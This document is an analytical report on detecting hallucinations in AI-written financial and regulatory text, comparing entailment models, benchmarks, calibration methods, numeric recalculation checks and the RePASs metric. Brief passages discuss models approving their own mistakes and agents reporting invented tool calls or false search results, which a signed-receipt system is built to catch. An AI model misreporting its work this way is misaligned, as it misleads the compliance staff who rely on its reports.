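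The records also vary little. Yuan and colleagues had removed outdated features and reduced the numerical ones to two values each, so many applicants share the same descriptions and the three models probably wrote many near-identical sentences about them. A fine-tuned model could do well by remembering which sentences were wrong. The scores of 0.77 to 0.84 are therefore best read as performance on text very similar to the training examples. Holding out whole applicants would be a fairer test, and holding out one of the three writing models would be fairer still. Each test part also contains only about 24 factual errors, so one extra miss lowers recall by four percentage points.

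Wu and colleagues also looked for self-evaluation bias, the tendency of a model to approve its own mistakes. They compared the support scores each language model gave to errors from its own family and to errors from other models. They conclude that the bias exists in some cases and that fine-tuning reduces it. But they report only how much the p-values changed, and a p-value depends on the number of examples as well as the size of the effect. They also left out the Llama models, whose untuned versions could hardly tell correct text from errors. The study gives a reason to be careful about letting a model check its own work, but it doesn't estimate how many more errors would get through.

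### FinNLI: from general to financial text

Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2025) built a larger test, *FinNLI*, at JPMorgan. They took premises from annual reports, filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and transcripts of earnings calls. For each premise, GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 70B wrote one hypothesis that should follow from it, one that should contradict it and one that should be neutral. They then filtered out pairs whose labels a model could guess from superficial features, such as the hypothesis's length or how many words it shared with the premise.

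The resulting dataset has 18,000 pairs for training and development, labelled by Llama, and 3,304 test pairs. Three annotators with finance backgrounds labelled each test pair, and the majority decided the label. They often disagreed with the language models. When GPT-4 was prompted to write a statement that followed from the premise, the annotators agreed that it did only 54% of the time. Many of the failures were real examples of unsupported claims, because they added information that the premise did not contain.

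| Model | Training | Macro F1 on FinNLI |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | General entailment data | 69.5% |
| BART-large | General entailment data | 72.1% |
| BART-large | General data, then FinNLI | 74.2% |
| RoBERTa-large | FinNLI | 74.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Prompted only | 74.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Prompted only | 78.6% |

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the three labels. In plain accuracy, BART fell from 89.9% on MNLI, the general collection, to 70.9% on FinNLI, and DeBERTa fell from 91.1% to 68.3%. Magomere and colleagues attribute these drops to the change of domain. The domain probably explains part of them, since BART did better on earnings calls (76%) than on annual reports and filings (70%), and MNLI includes telephone conversations and speeches. But the team also deliberately included pairs on which a general entailment model had disagreed with the intended label, and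 a test with many such pairs would be hard for general models on any subject.

Financial training did not guarantee better results. FinMA-7B and FinMA-30B, two language models tuned on financial tasks, scored 23% and 29%, while Llama-2-7B, a general model of the same family, scored 35%.

Fine-tuning on FinNLI improved BART by two points, and the best fine-tuned model beat untuned DeBERTa by five. At American Express, fine-tuning raised F1 by more than 50 points. Unlike the American Express data, FinNLI doesn't repeat facts about a small set of applicants. Its models were also trained on Llama's labels, many of which the experts would have changed. A firm that fine-tunes a detector on a narrow, repetitive task with expert labels might come closer to the American Express result. For varied questions about many rules, the FinNLI results seem like the better guide.

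The most common mistake on FinNLI was labeling a neutral pair as entailed, as it was in the test by Galimzianova and colleagues. Magomere and colleagues reviewed 60 of Llama 3.1 70B's 683 errors and judged 44% of the 60 to be ambiguous pairs rather than clear mistakes. In 26%, the model had assumed something the premise didn't state, and 16% needed financial knowledge.

A pair can be labelled entailment even if the hypothesis depends on some assumptions. In one example, the text describes a company with stable cash flow, a shrinking market share and rising costs, and the hypothesis says the company is probably under increasing financial pressure. This is labelled entailment because a finance expert would draw that conclusion. A detector trained on such pairs would suit a team that summarises filings, but it could be too lenient for checking statements about rules.

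Scores also depend on which model wrote the text. Without fine-tuning, BART scored 80% on pairs written by Llama but 65% on pairs written by GPT-4. Llama 3.1 70B scored 78.8% on Llama's pairs and 77.3% on GPT-4's, and Magomere and colleagues suggest that it may favour its own writing. But BART wrote none of the pairs and showed a much larger gap in the same direction, so Llama's pairs may have been easier for models without fine-tuning.

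### Where entailment models stand on general benchmarks

American Express and JPMorgan tested detectors from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones have done better on general text. The usual benchmark is LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 datasets in which people labelled claims as supported or unsupported by a document. Systems are evaluated without tuning to each dataset, although LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* recommends exploring separate thresholds in practice.

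By November 2026, small entailment models no longer led the overall ranking. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) lists five "decision models" at the top, which answer a closed question with a probability instead of generating text. The best, nimble-v4-max, has 27 billion parameters and a balanced accuracy of 79.5%. Hobbs and Hinson's product, which combines two decision models with a general language model, also scores 79.5%. It catches 77% of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 18% of supported ones. One of its decision models, used alone, catches 67% and wrongly flags 11%.

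Entailment models still do well on the benchmark's summaries of full-length news articles, a part that resembles compliance work. FactCG-DeBERTa-L scores 70.1% there, while the six systems with the best overall averages score between 63.9% and 67.8%. Hobbs and Hinson's product scores 76.5%, partly because it checks a summary one sentence at a time. However, this part has only 57 unsupported claims, of which the product caught 33. On ExpertQA, a set of questions written by experts, none of the leading systems scores above 61%, which is only a little better than guessing.

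This leaderboard tests new detectors, but more than half of its claims come from RAGTruth, a set of answers and summaries by older models such as GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mistral. RAGTruth's labels have also been public for years, so newer detectors may have seen them in training.

Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, used somewhat newer text as well. One of their test sets, FaithBench, contains summaries by ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash. To make the set hard, its builders chose articles on which detectors had disagreed. The table gives balanced accuracy when the detector checks each claim separately and when it checks the whole summary at once. Where GPT-4o is the detector, the table gives the best result from the prompts tested.

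| Detector | Parameters | RAGTruth summaries, by claim | RAGTruth summaries, whole | FaithBench, by claim | FaithBench, whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 110 million | 67.7% | 64.4% | 66.7% | 52.6% |
| MiniCheck-RoBERTa-L | 355 million | 70.5% | 66.3% | 61.6% | 55.0% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck | 7 billion | 73.3% | 79.4% | 60.1% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o | Not published | 75.7% | 85.1% | 65.3% | 65.9% |

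Splitting a summary into claims helped the two smallest models on both sets but made Bespoke-MiniCheck and GPT-4o worse on RAGTruth. The best way to split an answer therefore seems to depend on the detector. HHEM's score for whole FaithBench summaries is probably too low, because HHEM was one of the detectors whose disagreements were used to choose the set's articles.

Some widely quoted hallucination rates also come from HHEM. Vectara, which makes HHEM, uses a commercial version of the model and counts any summary that scores below 0.5 as a hallucination. Hobbs and Hinson quote rates of 6.5% to 19.2% for the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in October 2026. Each rate is the share of a model's summaries that the detector flagged, so if the detector wrongly flags 5% of good summaries, a model that never hallucinates would still get a 5% rate.

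A detector's accuracy on one task is a poor guide to its accuracy on another. In a test on 120 responses in *MuninAI* (2026), a version of MiniCheck reached an AUROC of 0.950 on RAGTruth's question answering but only 0.708 and 0.723 on its other two tasks. F1 also depends on how often the model that wrote the answers hallucinates. According to *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), 4.4% of GPT-4's answers to RAGTruth's questions contain a hallucination, and 51.2% of Llama-2-7B's do. A detector with 80% recall and a 10% false positive rate would have an F1 of 0.40 on GPT-4's answers and 0.84 on Llama's.

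### What happens when recall has to be high

An entailment score is not a reliable probability. In *HalluScan*, 74% of the entailment model's scores were between 0.9 and 1.0, whether or not the text was a hallucination. A threshold of 0.5 therefore does not guarantee that a compliance department will catch 95% of hallucinations, even if it accepts any number of false alarms.

Conformal calibration uses examples to set the threshold. The firm collects, say, 600 known hallucinations, scores them and sorts them from least to most suspect. It sets the threshold at about the 30th score, so that 95% of the examples score at least that high. If future hallucinations are drawn from the same mix as the examples, the detector will flag about 95% of them too. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) uses this approach to guarantee a minimum recall. *Principled Detection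 of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) calibrates on examples without hallucinations to limit the false alarm rate. Each method controls only one kind of error, and the rate of the other depends on how well the scores separate hallucinations from other text.

In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) measured how bad the other error can be. Sinha calibrated several detectors to aim for 95% recall and also tested GPT-4o-mini as a judge without calibration. The combined score in the table averages an entailment score with two measures of similarity to the source.

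| Detector | Test set | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined score | Answers swapped between questions | 96% | 0% |
| Combined score | RAGTruth | 95% | 88% |
| BART-MNLI entailment score | HaluEval (errors written by ChatGPT) | 94% | 100% |
| DeBERTa-v3 and BART-MNLI together | HaluEval | 93% | 57% |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | HaluEval | 67% | 7% |

On HaluEval, BART flagged every supported answer and still missed 6% of the hallucinations, which is worse than flagging every answer. The perfect result on swapped answers shows that artificial test sets can mislead, since an answer to a different question is much easier to spot than a subtle error in an otherwise correct answer. GPT-4o-mini raised few false alarms but missed a third of the hallucinations, so it did not meet the target either.

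Sinha's test puts entailment models at a disadvantage because BART compared each sentence with whole documents, and such models handle long premises badly. The MiniCheck result on RAGTruth's questions suggests that a model trained for the task can separate good answers from bad ones much better. Conformal calibration cannot provide that separation. *ConformalGuard* (2026) makes the same point about e-mail filtering. With GPT-4o scoring each message once, recall was 29% at a false positive rate of 0.5%. Averaging three scores per message gave finer scores and raised recall to 73% at almost the same false positive rate, with no change to the calibration method.

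Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested a related method that deletes doubtful claims from an answer. It sets the deletion threshold so that every remaining claim is correct in at least a chosen share of answers, such as 90%. A small DeBERTa model scored claims as well as or better than much larger language models. By the paper's estimates, it needed about a thirtieth of the computation of gpt-oss-20b for the same amount of text. At strict settings, however, every scorer deleted many true claims and left some answers empty. Empty answers count as correct under the guarantee.

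The guarantee also failed when the text changed. When Chen and colleagues calibrated the threshold on claims by GPT-4 and applied it to claims by Qwen3-4B, accuracy could fall below the guaranteed level, especially in mathematics. Accuracy also fell when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding enough false claims to the calibration set restored the guaranteed accuracy but left many more answers empty.

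A bank that changes its writing model would therefore have to calibrate again, which is harder with better models because they make fewer errors. If 0.5% of claims are hallucinations, the bank would have to label about 120,000 claims to find 600 hallucinations. With 72 known errors, as in the American Express data, the threshold for 95% recall would depend on three or four of them.

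## Can a detector check figures, dates and calculations?

Summaries of financial documents often contain numbers that appear nowhere in the source. For example, a filing lists revenue and profit, and the model writing the summary turns them into a margin, a growth rate or a total. An entailment model can compare such a claim with the right passage, but it has no step for doing the calculation. Ordinary software can calculate exactly, so the difficult part is choosing the right numbers and formula.

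### Why entailment models fail on derived figures

*VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) uses an Apple income statement as an example. The following figures from it are in millions of dollars.

| | 2025 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 416,161 | 391,035 |
| Cost of goods sold | 220,960 | 210,352 |
| Gross profit | 195,201 | 180,683 |

Suppose a model writes that Apple's gross margin was 46.2% in 2025. Gross margin is gross profit divided by revenue:

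2025: 195,201 / 416,161 = 46.9%

2024: 180,683 / 391,035 = 46.2%

The claim is wrong because it gives the previous year's gross margin. Neither that percentage nor the correct one appears in the table. To tell them apart, a detector has to use the definition of gross margin to pick two of the six cells, divide one by the other and compare the result with the claim.

An entailment model may label both percentages neutral, so the detector flags the correct one too. Or it may label both entailed, because the table and the claim are both about Apple's gross profit in 2025. Better search does not help, because the model already has the right passage. *FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) reports this failure for ratios and margins.

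Training on financial numbers can help. According to *FISCAL*, a version of MiniCheck trained on artificial financial claims does better than the original. But language models trained as detectors still make arithmetic mistakes. In an example from *MFMDQwen* (2026), a company's working capital deficit rose from $84,255 to $116,603, an increase of 38.39%, but the claim put it at approximately 38.33%. The detector labelled the claim "Entailed", although both deficit figures were in the document.

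### A different check for each type of claim

Guo and colleagues' FinGround system sorts claims into six types and checks each type differently. It first searches the text and tables of a filing, keeping each table cell with its row and column headings. A language model then splits the answer into claims and assigns each one a type. A cross-encoder trained on 8,400 financial examples matches the claims with evidence, and the detector labels each claim supported, contradicted or unverifiable.

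| Type of claim | Example of an error | Check | Share of test claims | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | Revenue of $42.3 billion instead of $38.7 billion | Match with the table cell | 31.2% | 88.1% |
| Temporal | A decline in the third quarter instead of the second | Extract and compare the period | 18.7% | 92.3% |
| Comparative | Growth of 15% instead of 8% | Recalculate | 16.8% | 89.7% |
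| Entity and attribute | The chief operating officer named as finance chief | Match names and roles | 14.3% | 95.6% |
| Computational | A gross margin of 62.4% instead of 58.1% | Rebuild the formula and recalculate | 13.8% | 90.2% |
| Regulatory | A made-up reference to a rule | Look the rule up | 5.2% | 91.8% |

For a computational claim, FinGround picks the formula from a library of 47 templates, takes the inputs from table cells and recalculates the result. It accepts the claim if the claimed and recalculated values are within 0.5% of each other. In the Apple example, it would divide 195,201 by 416,161, get 46.9% and reject the claim of 46.2%. But if it took the inputs from the 2024 column by mistake, it would accept the wrong claim.

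The detector is a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. It was trained on 3,200 examples labelled by GPT-4o, a process called distillation. Guo and colleagues tested it on 1,200 answers from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, with 4,847 claims in total.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.1% | 95.9% | 95.0% |
| FinGround's 8B model | 92.7% | 90.2% | 91.4% |
| HHEM 1.0 | 78.9% | 73.8% | 76.3% |
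| SelfCheckGPT | 69.4% | 76.5% | 72.8% |

The smaller model costs $0.003 per query, compared with $0.047 for GPT-4o. Its lead over HHEM comes partly from its training data, since HHEM's F1 rose to 81.7% when it was calibrated on 500 financial examples and given FinGround's search. The comparison also used an old version of HHEM, 1.0. On answers by Llama 3 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, FinGround's F1 fell to about 88%. The drop was smallest for computational claims, probably because the arithmetic is the same whatever the wording.

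Between 17% and 24% of the claims in this test were hallucinations, judging by the rates Guo and colleagues give for individual types. If only 0.5% of claims were hallucinations, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of about 20%.

The regulatory result matters most for compliance, but it rests on only about 21 hallucinations, or 8.3% of about 250 regulatory claims. Missing one more would lower recall by almost five percentage points. Looking up a rule also shows only that the rule exists, not that it supports the claim.

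### Near misses and tolerances

Guo and colleagues found that recall fell to 71.4% on near misses, where the wrong value is within 5% of the right one, though they tested only 50 claims. Most of the undetected errors were off by up to 0.3 percentage points or were amounts within 2% of the truth. A stricter numerical check caught 89% of the near misses but raised the false positive rate by 8.3 percentage points. Guo and colleagues recommend that a person check every number where small errors matter.

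Small errors often matter in financial reporting. Panda (2026), in *FinVerBench*, notes that 5% is a common rule of thumb for a material misstatement, but SEC guidance warns against relying on any numerical threshold alone.

FinGround's tolerance of 0.5% is also loose for large sums. Apple's operating expenses in 2025 were $34,550 million for research and $27,601 million for sales and administration, or $62,151 million in total. A claim that the total was $300 million higher would pass, as would the 38.33% in the working capital example. Hall and colleagues instead allow half a unit in the last digit that the filing reports, which is $0.5 million for figures in whole millions and 0.05 percentage points for percentages with one decimal. This catches far smaller errors, but it could reject a reasonable approximation such as "about 47%".

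Hedged wording such as "approximately", "roughly" and "may", which is common in compliance text, causes 52% of FinGround's false alarms. Another 31% come from restated figures, where a filing contains both the original number and a corrected one. Dating each value would help with restatements, but the detector would still have to identify which version the claim refers to.

### Who judged the final hallucination rates?

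FinGround also rewrites the claims it rejects. On FinQA, a set of questions about company reports, Guo and colleagues report that 3.6% of the claims in FinGround's final answers are hallucinations, compared with 18.6% for GPT-4o prompted to reason step by step. Some of this improvement comes from better search, since GPT-4o's rate was 11.3% when it used FinGround's search.

The paper doesn't say who or what judged the final answers to produce these rates. It defines the hallucination rate as the share of claims "classified as contradicted or unverifiable", which are the labels that FinGround's own detector assigns. Experts labelled the detector's test set, but neither the main text nor the appendices mention experts judging the final answers. According to one appendix, using GPT-4o as the detector lowers the rate on FinQA from 3.6% to 2.9%. The choice of detector therefore affects the rate,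 but this doesn't show whether the detector also judged the answers.

One result suggests that something other than FinGround's detector judged the final claims. In a version of FinGround that deletes rejected claims without rewriting them, the rate is still 3.6%. The detector had already accepted the remaining claims, so it should have found almost nothing wrong with them if it had judged them again. GPT-4o is a likely candidate, since it split every system's answers into claims for the comparison. But FinGround's detector was trained on GPT-4o's labels, so the two probably miss some of the same errors.

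Accuracy is a better test because FinQA comes with correct answers. FinGround answered 75.1% of the questions correctly, only 1.7 percentage points more than GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning. About a quarter of its answers were wrong, even though the paper counts only 3.6% of its claims as hallucinations. An answer can be wrong even when all its claims are supported, for example if it gives the correct margin for the wrong year. Still, the gap between the two rates is large enough to suggest that the judge missed some errors.

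Other figures in the paper conflict. A recall of 90.2% means the detector missed 9.8% of hallucinations, but the error analysis gives a miss rate of 8.6%. In one experiment on 200 computational claims, FinGround caught every error and had an F1 of 98.5%, but the breakdown by type gives 90.2%. The paper also describes the test labels both as experts' work and as GPT-4o's. This last conflict may not matter much, since F1 was 90.8% on 200 examples that experts labelled without seeing GPT-4o's labels.

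### The pilot with 24 analysts

Guo and colleagues also ran a four-week pilot at a financial services firm, in which 24 analysts sent the system 1,847 queries about 43 filings. The analysts reported 27 hallucinations that the system had missed. The paper gives this as a false negative rate of 3.8%, but 27 is 1.5% of 1,847. A rate of 3.8% would require a denominator of about 711.

The paper does not explain where that number comes from. It may be the number of queries on which FinGround rejected at least one claim. An appendix reports that this happened on about 38% of queries, which would be 702 of the 1,847.

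A false negative rate should be 100% minus recall. The pilot could not measure this rate because it counted only the misses that analysts noticed. If the system caught 684 hallucinations (711 minus 27) and missed 9.8% of the total, as it did on the test set, it would have missed about 74. The 27 that analysts noticed would be little more than a third of those.

About 15 of the 27 reported misses were computational claims whose inputs were not in the passages the search found. Guo and colleagues consider wrong derived figures the hardest errors for people to notice, so the unreported misses may include even more of them. The pilot is more useful as a guide to design. Analysts liked explanations that showed the source's figure next to the answer's, and a citation to the exact table cell let them check a claim in seconds instead of minutes.

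### Errors in reading tables

Recalculating a figure depends on reading the right table cells. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *FAITH* by hiding a number in a company's annual report and asking a model to restore it from its tables and the neighbouring sentences. The table below shows how often four models from 2024 and 2025 succeeded, with the number of test items in brackets.

| Model | One cell (1,606) | One measure compared across periods or categories (635) | Two measures (135) | Three or more measures (10) |
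|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 94.0% | 96.3% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.0% | 82.6% | 94.1% | 80% |
| GPT-4.1 | 91.1% | 90.4% | 77.8% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 34.7% | 40.9% | 53.3% | 10% |

The striking results in the last column rest on only ten items, so each item changes a score by ten percentage points. The test may also favour the first three models, because Zhang and colleagues kept only the numbers that all three had judged recoverable. Many of Llama's mistakes were errors of scale, such as "$150" for "$150 million". Correcting these alone would have raised its accuracy from 37.0% to 57.7%.

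One of the hardest items was the price that a property fund paid for a 90% stake in a venture. The venture had bought a shopping centre for $62.1 million, partly with a mortgage. A table gave an 18.1% share of the mortgage as $7.2 million, so the whole mortgage was about $39.8 million. Subtracting that from the purchase price leaves $22.3 million, of which 90% is $20.1 million. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 ignored the mortgage and answered $55.9 million. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the figure in the report, $20.2 million.

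A detector with a tolerance of 0.5% would reject the company's own figure, since $20.2 million is about 0.55% above the recalculated value. Because the inputs are rounded, the true price could be between about $19.7 million and $20.5 million. A fixed tolerance can therefore be too strict for a chain of calculations and too loose for a simple sum. A better check would calculate how much the rounding of the inputs could change the result.

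Requiring a model to quote its source does not always stop it from picking the wrong cell. In *Show Your Work*, Nandula (2026) asked ten small open models 1,000 questions about company filings, nearly all from 2026. The models had to give a number, a page and an exact quotation containing the number. Software checked whether the quotation was on the page and contained the number. Depending on the model and the setup, between 16 and 167 wrong answers per 1,000 still passed.

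In the plain setup, 57% of these errors had the wrong scale or unit, and 30% used a figure from the correct line but the wrong column or period. For example, one question was about a change in derivatives at Bank of America over the first nine months of 2025. Qwen3.5-9B quoted the correct line, which contained four figures, and answered −2,874. The correct figure, 3,145, was in the next column.

Many systems respond to a failed check by asking the model to try again. Nandula found that this raised accuracy by up to 3.9 percentage points but never reduced the number of wrong answers that passed, and significantly increased it for four models. A model that tries again may find a line that contains its wrong number. Letting models reason before they answered reduced these errors in all five ranked models that offered it. Nandula suggests that a stronger check would also require the column heading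 and the statement of units.

*FinanceComplexQA* (2026) describes similar failures, in which a model finds the right table but reads the wrong row, or finds the right company but the wrong period. Financial training does not necessarily help. In *Recognition Is Not Grounding* (2026), four models specialised in finance were all worse at extracting facts from filings than the general models they were built from.

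### Invented amounts that a pattern search misses

Financial training can also teach a model to invent numbers. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) trained Mistral-7B on financial writing tasks and had it summarise 240 texts, half of which contained no absolute figures. By their automatic count, the original model invented a currency amount in about 5% of its summaries, and the trained model did so in 82.5%. Adding financial questions and calculation exercises to the training raised this to 90.8%. The trained models had memorised stock phrases, and "USD 1011 million" appeared in half of the last version's summaries.

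Li and Liu counted these errors with a detector that searches for patterns. It checks for what they call overt errors by looking for numbers with a currency sign or code and checking whether the source contains them. A second search looks for amounts without a currency, such as "3.3 billion". Two people checked the detector on summaries of 50 of the texts.

| Type of error | Errors missed | Supported text wrongly flagged |
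|---|---|---|
| Amount with a currency | 1 of 88 (1.1%) | 7 of 54 (13.0%) |
| Amount without a currency | 34 of 73 (46.6%) | 2 of 53 (3.8%) |

Of the 34 missed amounts, 32 were in summaries of texts that contained no absolute figures. The detector had found no errors of this type for any of the three models across all 120 such texts. A compliance team relying on that result would have concluded that the models didn't make these errors.

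However, the true miss rate may be lower than 46.6%. The annotators sometimes disagreed about whether "3.3 billion" inside "USD 3.3 billion" should count as a separate error. If many of the missed amounts were like this, the currency search had probably flagged them already. On the other hand, Li and Liu left out all cases where the annotators disagreed, and those were probably harder than average.

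Six of the seven false alarms about currency amounts came from the original model, which had copied figures correctly from real filings but written them in a different format. A detector must convert amounts to a common form before comparing them. Zhang and colleagues do this by treating "$1,230 million" and "USD 1.23 billion" as equal and rounding both numbers to the precision of the coarser one. This avoids many false alarms, though it would also accept "$1 billion" for $1.23 billion.

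### Checks against structured records

Some sources are structured data, with a labelled field for each value. For example, US companies tag the figures in their SEC filings in a machine-readable format called XBRL. Each tag records what a figure measures, its period and its unit. Models often get these details wrong when they read a table.

VeriFin uses these tags to check an answer to a numerical question. A language model first proposes which items, period and formula the question requires. Software then takes the values from the tags. It accepts a formula only if the formula comes from the question, the sums declared in the filing, a definition in the filing's text or a registry of 59 metrics. The Z3 logic program then compares the answer with the calculated result. If VeriFin can't establish a value or the formula, it gives no verdict.

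The model that wrote the answer supplies neither the values nor the formula, so a wrong calculation by that model cannot support a wrong figure. Hall and colleagues tested VeriFin on six models' answers to three sets of questions, and it accepted no answer known to be wrong. The table shows VeriFin's results on answers by GPT-5.5, the strongest of the six models. The numbers of wrong answers rejected are calculated from the published accuracy.

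| Test set | Correct, accepted | Wrong, accepted | Correct, rejected | Wrong, rejected | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XBRLFiling (600 questions) | 560 | 0 | 37 | 3 | 0 |
| TAT-DQA (403 questions) | 282 | 0 | 28 | 13 | 80 |
| FinanceBench (67 questions, 2 not scored) | 34 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 20 |

An answer that VeriFin accepts seems very safe to use, but a rejection is much harder to interpret. On XBRLFiling, VeriFin rejected 40 of GPT-5.5's answers and only three of them were wrong, so its precision as a detector was 7.5%. Its precision was 87% on answers by the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B, because most of that model's answers were wrong.

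The false rejections mostly come from the steps before the calculation. In one case, VeriFin checked a correct answer about 2025 against figures for 2026. XBRLFiling also favours VeriFin, because Hall and colleagues built its questions from the same declared sums that VeriFin uses as formulas. On the other two test sets, VeriFin gave no verdict on 20% and 30% of GPT-5.5's answers.

A simpler method is to check whether the numbers in a document agree with each other. For example, assets must equal liabilities plus equity, and net income must be the same on the income statement and the cash flow statement. Panda inserted errors into the statements of 43 large US companies and tested a program with 15 such rules. The program raised no false alarms but caught only 52.8% of the errors. At its strictest setting, the size of an error made almost no difference, because the program caught even tiny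 errors in figures covered by a rule and missed even huge ones elsewhere.

Panda then extended the program to 30 rules. The extended program caught every error, but it also flagged every correct set of statements. Some of the new rules worked only if the listed items added up to the full total. One required capital expenditure to equal all cash spent on investing, even though that total also includes acquisitions and other investments. Adding rules helps only if the data include every item used in the rules.

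Banks also have structured records, such as transaction ledgers and customer files. If an AI agent searches a ledger and reports what it found, software can record the search and compare the report with that record. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes such a system. The software that runs the agent's tools writes a signed record of each result. The language model doesn't have the signing key, so it can't fake a record of a search that never happened.

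In a test with artificial errors, Basu's system caught 94.2% of references to invented tool calls, 91.3% of false statements that a search had found nothing and 87.6% of wrong counts. It added less than 15 milliseconds per response. The test covered general agents, with tasks such as searching e-mail, so the rates may not apply to bank records. An exact comparison should catch every wrong count, so the system presumably misses some because it fails to match the sentence with the right record.

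This approach works for deadlines too. Suppose a firm finds an error on Thursday, 2 April 2026 and has five business days to report it, counting from the next day. In England, where Good Friday and Easter Monday are public holidays, the deadline is 13 April. On the US federal calendar, which includes neither holiday, it is 9 April. Software can calculate both dates exactly if it has the date of discovery, the length of the period and the right calendar. But a person or model still has to read the rule correctly to establish when the period starts and which days count.

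## Can an entailment score tell whether a regulatory answer is complete?

Checking each claim against the source cannot reveal a duty that the answer leaves out. To catch an omission, software has to start from the rules and look for each duty in the answer.

*RegNLP in Action* (Gokhan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposed the Regulatory Passage Answer Stability Score (RePASs), which uses entailment models to measure an answer's support and completeness in one number. A research competition adopted it within months, and two of the teams found that they could score higher than the regulator's own experts by copying the rules into the answer.

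### Questions from 40 rule documents

The rules come from Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM), a financial centre in the United Arab Emirates with its own regulator. Gokhan and colleagues collected all 40 of ADGM's regulatory documents, about 640,000 words. GPT-4 Turbo then wrote questions from one or more passages, in the style of a compliance officer asking the regulator for guidance. A small entailment model removed poor matches between questions and passages. The dataset, ObliQA, has 27,869 questions, and about three quarters of them are based on a single passage.

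The dataset's task is called RIRAG (Regulatory Information Retrieval and Answer Generation). A system must find the relevant regulatory passages and then write an answer that includes every obligation in them, meaning every sentence that says what a firm must do.

ObliQA has no model answers for most of its questions, so RePASs compares an answer with the retrieved passages instead.

### How RePASs combines support and coverage

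The score has three parts. For an answer of N sentences and passages that contain M obligations:

E = (1/N) × Σᵢ maxⱼ P(source sentence j entails answer sentence i)

C = (1/N) × Σᵢ maxⱼ P(source sentence j contradicts answer sentence i)

O = (number of obligations that some answer sentence entails with a probability above 0.7) / M

RePASs = (E − C + O + 1) / 3

E is the familiar support score, and C is calculated the same way for contradictions. O, the obligation coverage, reverses the roles, with the answer as the premise and the rule as the hypothesis. A classifier based on LegalBERT, a language model trained on legal text, first identifies the obligations. A very small DeBERTa model computes E and C, and a larger one checks coverage.

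The support and coverage checks catch different errors. Suppose a rule requires firms to report errors within five days. The answer "Firms must report errors" follows from the rule, so it passes the support check. But it omits the deadline, so it doesn't entail the rule, and the coverage check should count the obligation as missed. If a rule only requires firms to record calls about client orders, "Firms must record calls" is broad enough to entail the rule, but the rule doesn't support it.

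Suppose an invented rulebook contains three obligations:

> A firm must verify a client's identity before opening an account. It must keep a record of the check for six years. It must repeat the check if it doubts the client's documents.

An answer correctly gives the first two and omits the third. With an entailment score of 0.96 and a contradiction score of 0.03, it gets:

(0.96 − 0.03 + 0.67 + 1) / 3 = 0.87

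That seems a high score for an answer that omits a third of the obligations. If the passages contain M obligations, each omission lowers the score by 1/(3M), which is 0.11 here but less than 0.02 when M is 20. The reduction is the same whether the missing obligation is trivial or one whose breach could lose the firm its licence.

The scale's zero point is also misleading. An answer that says "Please ask your legal department" has nothing to do with any rule, so it should score about zero on all three parts, for a total of about (0 − 0 + 0 + 1) / 3, or 0.33. To score zero, an answer would have to contradict the source in every sentence and cover nothing.

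### The regulator's experts look inconsistent

Gokhan and colleagues tested RePASs on real questions that ADGM's experts had answered. The paper has two versions, which report different totals for these answers, 0.859 and 0.810. The table compares both totals with GPT-4 Turbo's results. GPT-4 Turbo wrote its answers from passages found by a keyword search.

| Who wrote the answers | Version of the paper | Entailment | Contradiction | Coverage | RePASs |
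|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADGM experts | First | 0.837 | 0.260 | 1.000 | 0.859 |
| ADGM experts | Revised | 0.764 | 0.334 | 1.000 | 0.810 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | First | 0.769 | 0.238 | 0.220 | 0.583 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Revised | 0.308 | 0.123 | 0.214 | 0.466 |

The experts' coverage is the same in both versions, so the whole difference comes from the entailment model. Entailment is 0.073 lower in the revision and contradiction is 0.074 higher, and a third of the combined change of 0.147 is 0.049. The formula stayed the same, so Gokhan and colleagues probably changed the data or some detail of the scoring.

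In both versions, the experts' answers are scored as contradicting the rules more than GPT-4's are. The entailment model is more likely to be finding contradictions that aren't there, because it's hard to believe that the regulator's own staff misstate their rulebook more often than a language model from 2023.

The averages support this. For any one pair of sentences, the probabilities of entailment and contradiction can't add up to more than 1, but the experts' two averages add up to about 1.10 in both versions. Some of their sentences must therefore have scored highly for entailment with one source sentence and for contradiction with another. This can happen when one rule requires large firms to report monthly and the next requires small firms to report quarterly. An answer that correctly repeats the first rule may seem to contradict the second.

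If most scores are close to 0 or 1, a contradiction average of 0.334 means that the model labels about a third of the experts' sentences as contradictions. At a prevalence of 5%, a detector with a false positive rate of 33% would have a precision of only about 14%, even if it caught every hallucination. The entailment average of 0.764 similarly suggests that no single source sentence supports about a quarter of the experts' sentences. Some of those flags may be fair, since an expert can add a correct explanation that isn't in the passages.

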